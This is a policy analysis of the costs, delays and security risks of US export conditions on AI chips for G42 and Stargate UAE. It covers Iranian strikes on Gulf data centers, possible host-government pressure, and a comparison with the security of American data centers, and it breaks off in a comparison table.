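The largest figure anyone has given is the $1.7–2 billion of Chinese equipment that G42 told CSIS it had scrapped. The real loss was smaller because the equipment had depreciated. If the figure was the purchase price and the equipment was on average three years into a five-year life, G42 lost two-fifths of that, or about $700–800 million. G42 would have replaced some of the equipment with Nvidia chips anyway. But the figure doesn't include the cost of removing the equipment or any interruption to customers.

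G42 hasn't said how much it spends on guards, vetting, monitoring and audits, but one executive told the CSIS researchers that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance". A rough calculation suggests that this might have been true in 2024 but matter less now, because compliance takes a smaller share of revenue at larger sites. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates that a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If such a site needed 100 extra people for security and compliance, at $200,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year, or less than 1% of revenue. At a 21-megawatt site, the size of the one CSIS toured, the same team would cost about 4% of revenue. Even a small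 site needs guards at every hour and someone to read the logs, so staffing doesn't shrink in proportion to its size.

The UAE doesn't seem to have much of a cost advantage to absorb the extra spending. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimates that building and running a 100-megawatt site would cost a similar amount there and in the United States. Buildings are cheaper in the UAE, but energy is more expensive. The estimates are provisional because nobody had yet built a site that large in the UAE.

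### Customers who go elsewhere

The G42 executive gave no numbers for the customers the company was losing to less strict competitors, but losing them could cost it more than all the guards and auditors. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 5% more revenue would raise a data center's lifetime value by about 8.5%, because most of its costs would stay the same. If losing revenue has a similar effect in reverse, a permanent 5% loss would hurt the owner more than opening a year late.

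The loss is that large only if the chips stand idle. When demand exceeds supply, another customer replaces the one that left. If a customer left because it had something to hide, the check worked, and the lost revenue is part of its cost.

Strict controls also bring in business. According to Semafor, G42's security measures helped it win chip licenses and the Microsoft partnership during the Biden administration. Microsoft apparently found its own license terms tolerable, since it announced in November 2025 that it would ship more chips under "stringent" safeguards as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment in the UAE (Associated Press, 2025).

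The executive wanted Washington to standardize the requirements and apply them to companies worldwide. Competitors would then also have to pay for compliance, so customers would have less reason to leave, but compliance would not get any cheaper.

### What six months of delay costs

Almost a year passed between the US-UAE deal and the first confirmed delivery of chips. The two governments announced their AI partnership on May 15, 2025, and G42 got approval for its chips six months later, on November 19. On May 8, 2026, the UAE ambassador said in a speech that the first batch had reached the UAE, according to the embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026).

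The cost of such a wait depends on how much the owner has already spent. The Straits Times puts Stargate UAE at $30 billion for one gigawatt, so at that rate the first 200 megawatts would cost about $6 billion. If the owner had spent all of that and then waited six months for permission to switch on, investors who could have earned 10% a year elsewhere would forgo $300 million ($6 billion × 10% × ½).

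But an owner waiting for a chip license usually hasn't bought the chips. CSIS calculates that chips account for nearly half the cost of a large AI data center and its energy supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that all the computing equipment together makes up about 80% of the cost of a data center. The loss shrinks accordingly:

| What the owner has paid for | Money tied up | Cost of six idle months |
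|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the chips | $6 billion | $300 million |
| Everything except the chips, if they are half the cost | $3 billion | $150 million |
| Only the building, power and cooling, if computing equipment is 80% of the cost | $1.2 billion | $60 million |
| Half of the building, power and cooling | $0.6 billion | $30 million |

If the cluster costs only $10 billion, the lowest published price, all of these amounts fall by two-thirds.

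The table leaves out revenue. At the Carnegie study's rate, 200 megawatts would earn about $2.4 billion in six months. The owner doesn't lose all of that, because a site that opens late can also close late, and it has no electricity bill in the meantime. Phillips-Robins and colleagues account for this by estimating a site's value over its whole life, and find that a six-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center $353 million out of about $10 billion. For 200 megawatts, that would be roughly $700 million. This figure already includes the effect of postponed income, so adding the $300 million to it would count part of the loss twice.

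In the same study, a data center in the UAE is worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States, mainly because it opens sooner. The difference is about $350 million for a 100-megawatt data center, almost exactly what a six-month delay costs. A license that delayed the opening by six months could therefore eliminate the UAE's advantage, even before counting the effects of the war.

A data center can still open on time if its license comes late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that before the war, a large data center in the UAE took about 22 months to go from project approval to first operation. Twenty-two months from May 2025 is March 2027. G42 could pour concrete and install cooling while it waited for the license, and it had approval for its first chips long before a typical site would have been ready for them. The wait probably cost Stargate UAE much less than $300 million.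 It would have cost more at a finished building, such as a Microsoft site with spare power and customers waiting.

The Middle East Institute argues that regulatory delay also reduces returns because new chips soon outperform old ones. This is a serious problem for a company that already has chips in a warehouse, but one that hasn't ordered yet can buy the newer model.

Not knowing how long a delay will last can cost a company more than the delay itself. One G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that he supported letting the United States keep the newest chips to itself for a period such as six months. A company can plan around a fixed wait by ordering later and scheduling construction to match. It can't do that if the answer might come next week or next year, and lenders may charge more for the risk. An Emirati official complained about American rules that kept changing, saying, "as a partner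 we need stability."

### Security, bargaining or slow officials?

Much of the delay seems to have come from negotiations over money, so not all of it should be counted as a cost of security. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the UAE had not yet finalized its promised investments in the United States and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick treated them as a crucial requirement. Soon afterwards, nearly five months after the deal, BIS licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies such as Oracle. According to Arabian Business, citing Bloomberg, officials issued these licenses once the UAE had made concrete plans to invest as much in the United States. Microsoft had already received licenses in September.

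Others blamed administrative problems for the delay. Al-Monitor's *Why the Nvidia-UAE chip deal has stalled* (2025) pointed to regulatory and logistical hurdles. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst quoted by Semafor, suspected "bandwidth issues", meaning the administration had too few people to handle all its deals. Just Security adds bureaucratic infighting and real security concerns at the State Department, in Congress and among the intelligence agencies.

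The order of the approvals gives a rough idea of how much security concerns added to the delay. American companies in the UAE had licenses by early October, while G42 waited about six weeks longer. If bargaining and slow administration caused G42's wait until October, and doubts about the company caused the extra six weeks, those doubts would account for about $70 million of the $300 million under the table's most expensive assumption, that $6 billion sat idle. The six weeks would cost about $14 million if only the building, power and cooling had been paid for.

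This division is approximate. Officials may also have used the first five months to work out security terms, and investment may have caused some of G42's extra wait. Semafor reported that G42 had little left to offer on security by October because its controls already met industry standards. If so, more safeguards would not have brought the approval much sooner.

Security conditions alone don't easily explain the timing of deliveries either. Arabian Business reported that Saudi Arabia's Humain, approved on the same day as G42, received its first chips within weeks. The Commerce Department had announced the same requirements for both companies. G42's unpublished terms may have been stricter, or its building may not have been ready. The war also disrupted shipping, but it began more than three months after the approval.

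Politics can still delay companies that need licenses. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that Gulf governments worried in November 2026 that upheaval in Nvidia's leadership would make Washington more reluctant to approve exports. Any resulting delay would come from depending on American permission, whatever safeguards the buyer had in place.

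### Is matching investment a cost?

The investment demands involve far more money than G42 has spent on security. The UAE has committed $1.4 trillion to the United States over a decade, according to its ambassador, though this also covers energy and manufacturing. Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as promising that what the company builds in the UAE "we will continue to match in the US".

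An investor owns what it buys, so a demand to invest in the United States costs it only the difference between what the money earns there and what it would have earned elsewhere. If G42 matched $6 billion of spending in Abu Dhabi with a data center in Texas, and earned one percentage point less a year than on its best alternative, the demand would cost it $60 million a year. If the Texas site earned more than the alternative, the demand would cost nothing.

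The second case is quite possible. GovAI found that American sites cost about the same as Emirati ones, and the American sites are farther from Iranian missiles. Emirati investors also wanted a share of American AI before anyone required them to invest. MGX joined OpenAI's Stargate program in January 2025, four months before the two governments announced their deal. Some of the promised investment would therefore have happened anyway.

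Matching investment is a term of a bargain over where to build, not a security rule, so critics who say that security rules held back the Gulf's data centers should leave its cost out of their total.

### Did strict terms push buyers toward China?

A more serious objection is that strict terms could defeat their own purpose. If American chips come late and with many conditions, buyers may turn to Huawei, and Washington would lose both the sale and its influence. A senior Microsoft representative told the CSIS researchers that Huawei was exploiting the slow American approvals "to the extreme". An Emirati official said that Chinese technology was inferior, but that the UAE had to get advanced technology from somewhere.

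When G42 had to wait, though, it mostly looked for other American suppliers. According to Semafor, it added computing capacity in the United States and built relationships with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. It was already the largest customer of Cerebras, a Californian chip company, and was running one of its clusters in California. This helped G42 depend less on Nvidia, but exporting these companies' chips also requires licenses.

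Humain made similar choices, and its license requirement did not stop it from buying American technology. In May 2025, it planned to install 500 megawatts of AMD equipment, worth about $10 billion, and as much again from Nvidia, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. It also signed a preliminary agreement with Qualcomm and a $5 billion deal with Amazon. In October 2026, after more than a year of license requirements and with the UAE now exempt from most of them, Humain announced plans for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, Hancock reports.

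These choices are weaker evidence than they look, because China had few chips to sell. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that China's output of AI chips, measured by computing power, was only 1–4% of the United States' in 2025 and would be 1–2% in 2026. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that America's technological lead was the main reason they were willing to break with China on AI. If Huawei became able to deliver hundreds of thousands of good chips within a month, the same delays might have a very different effect.

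Gulf investors have also spread their money more widely than their chip orders. CSIS noted that Saudi Arabia was expanding joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime, and had invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models. More recently, according to Just Security, MGX increased its investment in a data center near Paris that will serve the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco invested in a French quantum computing company. Just Security sees these French investments as a way to keep options outside both the American and Chinese systems. Export conditions may have encouraged Gulf investors to diversify, but so may the war and the normal wish of a large investor not to depend on one country.

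The evidence so far suggests that strict terms did not drive G42 or Humain to Chinese chips in 2025 and 2026, when Washington had a strong bargaining position, but that long, unexplained delays gave Huawei a sales argument. It also suggests that Washington could have avoided some of those delays without weakening any safeguards.

### Who pays?

G42 paid most of the direct costs. It scrapped equipment and hired compliance staff, and it could not easily pass the expense on to customers because they were free to leave. Its owners, including Sheikh Tahnoun and Microsoft, a minority shareholder, therefore bore much of the cost.

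American companies bore some of the cost of the delay. Nvidia had to wait for its money, but probably not for long, since other buyers wanted the same chips. If it had been unable to sell 35,000 GB300s to anyone else for six months, waiting for the $1 billion would have cost it about $50 million at a 10% annual rate. Emirati hospitals and businesses may also have gotten AI services later or sent their requests abroad.

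G42 also got less capacity than it sought, with approval for the equivalent of 35,000 chips rather than 100,000 a year, according to Just Security. Not getting the other 65,000 would have been a loss only if G42 had buildings, power and customers ready for them. Just Security found signs that regional demand for top-end chips was weakening, so some might have gone unused.

Companies that have done nothing wrong can lose much more when Washington suddenly tightens the rules. On November 26, 2026, a week after new license requirements for several countries took effect, The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped deliveries to the region. A Malaysian data center with only local customers may now have an empty hall because of what other companies did. A published standard that honest operators could meet in advance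 would reduce such losses.

Since the July rule, no export license has required G42, in the UAE, to keep up its vetting, monitoring and audits or to turn away doubtful customers. The vetting, monitoring and audits cost it money every year, and it loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away, so it could save money by doing less of any of these. It has no financial reason to undo its replacement of Huawei equipment, because it can't recover the money it spent on that.

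## What can war or the host government do that license conditions cannot prevent?

An export license binds the company that holds it. It can't stop Iran from firing missiles or the Emirati government from sending police into a data center on its own territory. Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf several times in 2026. Nobody has reported the Emirati government acting against one.

### The attacks of 2026

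The war began on February 28 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. On March 1, Iranian drones hit Amazon cloud data centers in the Gulf. Bloomberg reports in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) that Amazon confirmed drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware reports in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud company.

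Much of the harm was indirect. Amazon reported structural damage and lost power, and at some sites the water used to put out fires damaged equipment. Amazon divides its UAE cloud into three "availability zones", which it keeps apart so that one accident can't disable them all. The drones knocked out two of the three on the same day. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that standard cloud backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

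The outage has lasted for months. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon announced in mid-September that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update "in the coming months".

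Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. It later threatened Microsoft, Google and Apple too, and a strike hit an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. This complicates Washington's security policy, because an American operator makes it harder for a barred customer to rent the chips but also gives Iran a reason to attack the data center.

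In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted, The Straits Times reported.

A ceasefire in April ended the heaviest attacks on the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) dates a ceasefire between the United States and Iran to June 17 and its collapse to July. The Revolutionary Guard then retaliated for American strikes, which included the bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant, by firing cruise missiles at Amazon's sites in Bahrain. It claimed to have destroyed one. Satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg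 showed damage at two sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Amazon's customers seem not to have noticed any disruption, because the region was already offline.

By early December there was still no settlement. According to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026), Donald Trump had ruled out a deal with Iran. On December 3, US forces destroyed an Iranian sea drone that was trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the second in a week (Pavithran, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says*). Pakistan offered to host new talks, and Iran's president said he was open to dialogue. Saudi Arabia had just intercepted another missile aimed at Riyadh by Yemen's Houthi rebels, who are allied with Iran, so Humain's projects are exposed as well.

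Air defenses help a great deal, but they don't make a large site safe. Iran launched more than 3,000 drones and ballistic missiles at the UAE before the April ceasefire, and the defenders intercepted most of them, according to ABC News' *United Arab Emirates says military solutions offer no quick off-ramps to crisis* (2026). Even a 99% interception rate would have let about 30 through.

### The redesigned campus

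Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. They had intended to build a single campus of 26 square kilometers, but four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it will now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

The first phase, Stargate UAE, would stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. The other 4 gigawatts would probably go to several locations. Officials are considering putting some buildings underground and placing those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Reuters points to ranges in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, backup power and cooling, and probably blast-resistant concrete.

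G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned but that the details were "subject to continuous review", so its statement does not contradict anything Reuters described. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how the plan would affect the cost and schedule. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that construction continued during the war after the companies took steps to protect their workers.

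Backup power and cooling may do more than concrete to keep a data center running during an attack. Even a data center inside a mountain needs power lines running in and cooling equipment on the surface, because servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. An attacker who destroyed those could shut it down without damaging the chips. Burying the servers would still protect the most expensive part of the data center, and the operator could restart them after repairing the power and cooling.

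Spreading data centers across several sites also has limits. Amazon's UAE sites were already separate, but Iran hit two zones in one day. A network of ten sites would lose a smaller share of its capacity to each hit, but customers would be safest with a copy of their data in another country. Emirati law makes that difficult for some customers, including hospitals.

### Does dispersal make the chips harder to guard?

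Five smaller sites would probably cost more to secure than one large campus, though the extra cost is manageable. A square campus of 26 square kilometers has a boundary of about 20 kilometers, while five equal square sites with the same total area have a combined boundary of about 46 kilometers. Each site would also need its own gates, guards and storeroom for spare parts, and a team that can respond to an alarm at night.

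An inspector could still check a random sample of 300 chips drawn from one list for the whole country, but the owner could move chips between sites to hide that some were missing. Fujairah is about 200 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, a few hours by truck, so inspectors would have to visit several sites on the same day or seal the racks they had already counted. Measuring signal delay would help if each site had its own trusted server.

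Underground sites would also be harder to watch from outside. Epoch AI follows construction at Stargate UAE with satellite images, which wouldn't show activity inside a mountain. If the same mountain held Emirati military data, the armed forces would have a good reason to refuse American inspectors entry.

An attack can create an opportunity to divert chips. Firefighters and salvage crews have to get in quickly, and nobody will check their work histories first. The owner may later report that the strike destroyed 5,000 chips, worth some $145 million at about $29,000 each. An auditor would have to match serial numbers to burned circuit boards to be sure that none had been diverted. An operator can prepare by keeping an up-to-date inventory outside the country and agreeing with the sellers in advance on how to account for wreckage.

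### What the war does to the finances

The Gulf's main commercial advantage was speed, and the war threatens it. Just Security considered a case with a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and a yearly war insurance premium of 0.5% of capital spending. On those assumptions, which it calls relatively conservative, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

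Two of the authors helped build the model behind this result, which comes from the Carnegie study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The study estimates the value of a 100-megawatt data center over 12 years, plus the site's value at the end, in ten countries. It assumes that the owner is a large cloud company using Nvidia's GB200 systems and paying with its own cash. Phillips-Robins and colleagues caution that much of the relevant data is proprietary and that the trends are more reliable than any single figure.

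The three assumptions can be combined in a rough calculation. If 100 megawatts costs $3 billion, in line with Stargate UAE's $30 billion for a gigawatt, and computing equipment accounts for 80% of that, the equipment costs $2.4 billion.

| Wartime assumption | Calculation | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay | The study's figure for an American site | $353 million |
| 10% higher construction costs | 10% of $600 million | $60 million |
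| War insurance for 12 years | $15 million a year, discounted at 10% | About $100 million |

The total is a little over $500 million. In the same study, the UAE's prewar advantage over the United States was about $350 million, which would leave the Emirati site roughly $160 million behind. That gap is less than 2% of the site's value, well within the uncertainty of such a model. The result depends mostly on how long the war delays construction. An 18-month delay would drop the UAE to fourth place among the study's ten countries.

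Borrowing makes delay more expensive. According to the study, interest keeps accumulating on money a developer borrowed in advance, and lenders may renegotiate or withdraw.

Insurance alone would cost $150 million a year on a $30 billion cluster, at an annual premium of 0.5%. A gigawatt of chips could earn about $24 billion a year at the rate the Carnegie study uses, so the premium would be well under 1% of revenue. But 0.5% seems optimistic for a site that Iran has threatened by name. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit, it would cover a total loss once in 200 years. If insurers put the risk at 2% a year, the premium would be at least $600 million.

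The war may also affect who is willing to work there. Just Security points to Israel, where a nonprofit representing advanced industries warned that many employees had sought to relocate in recent years. The UAE depends far more than Israel on foreign workers, who can leave. An operator short of engineers will be tempted to vet the remaining applicants less carefully.

None of this has driven the American companies out. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June argued that major companies "aren't going to walk away". OpenAI's new agreements in Abu Dhabi in November, which Lee reported, support that view. Companies may also build there for reasons that a cost model doesn't capture. GovAI suggests subsidies, business that investment in the country could bring, and a hedge against delays in the United States.

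### What the Emirati government could do

Any government has power over buildings and people on its territory. The Emirati authorities could send inspectors into a data center. They could also order an employee to hand over records or a password, forbid the employee to tell anyone, and arrest an employee who refused.

The government could apply milder pressure by cutting the electricity, and could deny that the cut was meant as pressure. The full campus would need so much of the country's power that on a very hot day, or after an attack on a power station, officials might have to choose between the servers and people's air conditioning. OpenAI therefore couldn't easily tell whether a power cut was a warning or the result of a real shortage.

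The most drastic step a host government could take would be to seize the chips. The Emirati constitution lets the state take private property for the public benefit if it follows the law and pays fair compensation. The state might not need that power at Stargate UAE, because G42 probably owns the chips there and the country's national security adviser controls G42. He could have the company lock others out of the site, and the United States would then face a breach of contract rather than an expropriation.

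The Emirati government's record gives some cause for concern. CSIS cites reporting by Wired that the government and DarkMatter, a company it controlled, carried out covert hacking and mass surveillance for years. Their targets included journalists, human rights activists and members of the opposition. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it.

This record concerns spying on people, and there is no public evidence that Emirati services have tried to steal an AI model. The record suggests that they might be more interested in what users type than in model weights. OpenAI now processes some customers' requests entirely in the UAE, and a server has to decrypt a request to answer it. Export license conditions are mainly meant to keep technology from China, so they would be poorly suited to protecting a dissident's questions to a chatbot even if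 they still applied.

### What holds the host back

An open seizure would hurt the UAE badly, because Nvidia would stop supplying chips and the seized ones would soon be outdated. Breakdowns alone would reduce the number of working chips slowly. If 2% of 35,000 chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 31,600 would still work after five years, or about 20,700 if 10% failed each year. The UAE would lose more by missing several new generations of chips while competitors bought them. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that the deals would deepen the Gulf's reliance on American hardware and software, provided Washington enforced tight security protocols.

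While the war continues, the strongest restraint on the UAE is probably its need for American help against Iranian missiles, which makes it unlikely to seize an American company's servers. Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the Emirati president, said in November that the conflict had made relations with the United States "even more important" and central to his country's ability to defend itself, ABC News reported. The UAE also has large investments in the United States, which Washington could freeze.

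Emirati officials make a similar case for their reliability. "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S.," a senior strategist told the CSIS researchers. The government wants AI to provide 20% of the economy outside oil by 2031, which it can't achieve if foreign companies are afraid to bring their technology. It has also accepted costs, including the scrapped Huawei equipment, and it openly supported Washington in a war that brought thousands of drones and missiles down on the country. The argument is good, because a state that planned to confiscate the chips would be very unlikely to have tied so much of its economy to their supplier.

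Shared interests make seizure unlikely, but they do little to prevent spying. The UAE would lose its chip supply and its reputation only if somebody found out, and a security service that secretly copied records from a server might face no consequences. Those shared interests could also change. CSIS advises realism about the UAE's interest in hedging between the United States and China.

### Leverage without a threat

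The United States also depends on the UAE, and that dependence will grow as the campus expands. In 2025, critics quoted by Just Security accused Washington of outsourcing "the most critical infrastructure of the 21st century" to the highest bidder. In July 2026, Just Security warned that the new export rule would increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy.

That influence wouldn't require anyone to mention seizure. Suppose OpenAI ran a third of its servers in Abu Dhabi and BIS wanted to take G42 off the approved list for hiding a Chinese customer. OpenAI would have a strong reason to ask BIS to wait. The Pentagon might ask too, since it needs Al Dhafra air base. Emirati officials could delay approving visas and new power connections until the matter was settled.

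The UAE doesn't have that kind of leverage yet. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would only match the capacity running at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, by December 2025. The full campus would be 25 times as large as that first phase.

The Diffusion Rule's 7% cap on the share of a company's computing power in a country like the UAE is the only published condition that would have limited both this leverage and the damage from a war, but BIS never enforced it. A company that kept to the cap could have lost all its computing power in that country, to a missile or to the government, and still had at least 93% of its total capacity.

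## Are these sites as secure as data centers in the United States?

A data center in Texas is out of range of Iran's missiles and outside the jurisdiction of the Emirati police. It can still serve barred customers, employ dishonest technicians and protect model weights poorly, and American law requires its operator to do little about these risks.

### What the United States requires at home

An American company needs no export license to buy GB300s for a site in Texas, so BIS has no license to attach conditions to. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies building in the United States, lists the main federal requirements. The government can review foreign investments, and some land deals near military bases, for national security risks. A Justice Department program restricts arrangements that would give China and certain other countries access to sensitive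 data. Export controls cover technology that leaves the country. None of these sets a general standard for guards, staff vetting or the protection of weights at a commercial data center. Beyond these requirements, the guide advises companies to check who their cloud customers are and trace where equipment and its software come from.

Customers can require stricter security by contract, as federal agencies do. To hold federal data, a cloud company needs FedRAMP approval and must explain how it screens staff who handle sensitive data. The Defense Department also requires anyone working with its most sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. These rules apply to the servers that hold government data, but not to a neighboring hall where a developer trains a commercial model.

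California, New York and Illinois have started to regulate AI developers with laws that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). From January 1, 2027, Illinois will also require large developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Morrison Foerster adds that annual independent audits will follow in 2028. BIS no longer separately controls copies of the weights in Abu Dhabi. The Illinois requirement may cover those copies because it applies to the developer, but the state would find it hard to check on them there.

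*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the federal government's own framework for frontier models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it required anything of data centers.

Security at most commercial sites is still largely a private decision, but several groups want the U.S. government to do more. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report that urged the government to give AI this status, which would give the industry access to federal security services. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for a body to coordinate the agencies involved. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the developers'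 security should be a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision".

### What outside experts found

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed public assessment of American sites. The Harris brothers work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They researched it for a year and visited a leading American company's data center with former special forces members who specialize in cyberespionage.

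Attackers have stolen intellectual property from an American AI data center, according to officials and data center operators cited in a report that Perrigo covers in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. In another case, attackers targeted a single component whose loss would have shut a site down for months. The report also describes an attack that might cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Many of the parts needed for repairs come mostly from China and have long waiting lists, so China could prolong an outage by delaying deliveries.

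Harris and Harris also criticize security at the companies that develop the models. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two weaknesses that could let a state steal weights. Staff had reported one of the weaknesses on the company's internal chat, but it went unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims "appear outdated" and that it has a rigorous security program. Several researchers thought security had improved over the previous year, but Harris and Harris still judged it "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks".

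Their findings deserve some caution. The report's public version omits the details of the $20,000 attack, so outsiders can't check the figure, and companies may have fixed many of the problems since April 2025. War on the Rocks (2025) also describes American AI labs as badly exposed, but it relies on the same report and so isn't independent confirmation. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also concludes that AI data centers are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states.

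When Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025, it acknowledged that the standard did not cover state programs that specifically target the company.

### Engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

Even the Defense Department's stricter rules did not keep people in China from working on its systems. In 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's cloud. The data there was unclassified, but some of it directly supports military operations.

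Microsoft got around the citizenship rule with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who typed in the engineers' commands. An engineer in China took on a repair, met an escort on a video call and sent the commands. The escort copied them into the federal system, often without understanding them. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, requiring a clearance but only preferring technical skills. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. A former Microsoft engineer said that escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

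Microsoft said that its global staff had no direct access to customer data and that it reviewed requests for safety. ProPublica did not establish that any of the engineers had attacked the systems. But the arrangement gave Chinese intelligence an obvious opportunity, because it could recruit one of the engineers or place its own officer in the job.

Axios reported that Microsoft's 2024 license for its site in the UAE denied access to people physically in China. For a time, that condition was stricter than the one Microsoft followed in practice for staff working on the Pentagon's cloud.

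The security plan Microsoft submitted did not mention its operations in China or foreign engineers, according to ProPublica, although the company had repeatedly said it disclosed the arrangement. Government reviewers therefore could not have learned about the arrangement from the plan. G42's compliance documents could have similar omissions, and a reviewer could not detect them by reading the documents alone.

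Microsoft stopped using the engineers on Defense Department systems in July 2025, soon after the story became public. The Pentagon sent the company a letter about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation, ProPublica reported. In September, the Pentagon banned staff based in China from its cloud systems and required technically qualified escorts and detailed logs, according to ProPublica. Microsoft had also used escorts to supervise foreign engineers on a cloud service for other agencies, including part of the Justice Department (ProPublica).

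The lapse became public because current and former workers talked to reporters. A worker in Abu Dhabi with similar doubts would take a bigger risk by doing the same, given the Emirati government's record of spying on journalists. The United States was no better at preventing this lapse than one would expect of the UAE. It is probably better at exposing such lapses, although this one took almost ten years to come out.

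### What the CSIS researchers saw in the UAE

Nobody has published an equally detailed investigation of a Gulf site. The closest is the CSIS account of a research trip to the UAE in October 2024. Four members of the delegation wrote it: Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, Lennart Heim of RAND and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment. CSIS arranged some of the meetings itself and others with help from the Emirati embassy in Washington. The embassy also suggested people to meet, and the delegation could decline these suggestions.

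The group spoke with senior officials and with executives from Microsoft and G42, then toured the 21-megawatt data center built for Microsoft. The companies said its security matched ordinary US commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence against this claim, and what they saw looked consistent with normal industry practice. But they wrote that computer security often depends on technical details, and that they did not have enough detail to judge how effective it was.

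The Emirati government paid for some members' travel, but this doesn't seem to have secured their approval. Winter-Levy later co-wrote Just Security's critique of the July 2026 rule.

Visitors on a guided tour can see whether the server rooms have windows, whether a guard checks badges, whether the cooling controls are on a separate network cabinet, and whose name is on the equipment. They can also ask an unexpected question and watch how the staff react.

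Visitors can't see who has the administrator passwords, where the encryption keys are or whether a network switch contains a hidden flaw. A visitor to the Pentagon's cloud data centers could have toured every hall without learning about the engineers in China. Visitors also see only the building the host chose, on a day when everyone expects them. Khazna reportedly had 24 data centers in the country at the time, with a total capacity of 360 megawatts, so the researchers saw about 6% of its capacity.

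Visitors to the Emirati site reported fewer problems, but that does not mean it was more secure. The Harris brothers brought specialists in breaking into systems and asked insiders about past attacks, while the CSIS group were policy researchers. The brothers' team might have found just as many weaknesses at the G42 site.

The CSIS researchers mainly doubted the security standards themselves, in both countries. They wrote that commercial security is mostly meant to protect privacy and stop ordinary cybercrime, not to withstand a full-scale attack by a state such as China.

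### The five dangers, at home and in the Gulf

The evidence is uneven because American sites have had more scrutiny and the large Gulf sites are new or unfinished. The last column is a judgment based on public information.

| Danger | Evidence from the United States | Evidence from the Gulf | Where the risk seems lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | Prosecutors say that smugglers bought restricted servers through a Californian company. | No public account describes a diversion from an American-operated site, but large shipments began only recently. | Unclear |
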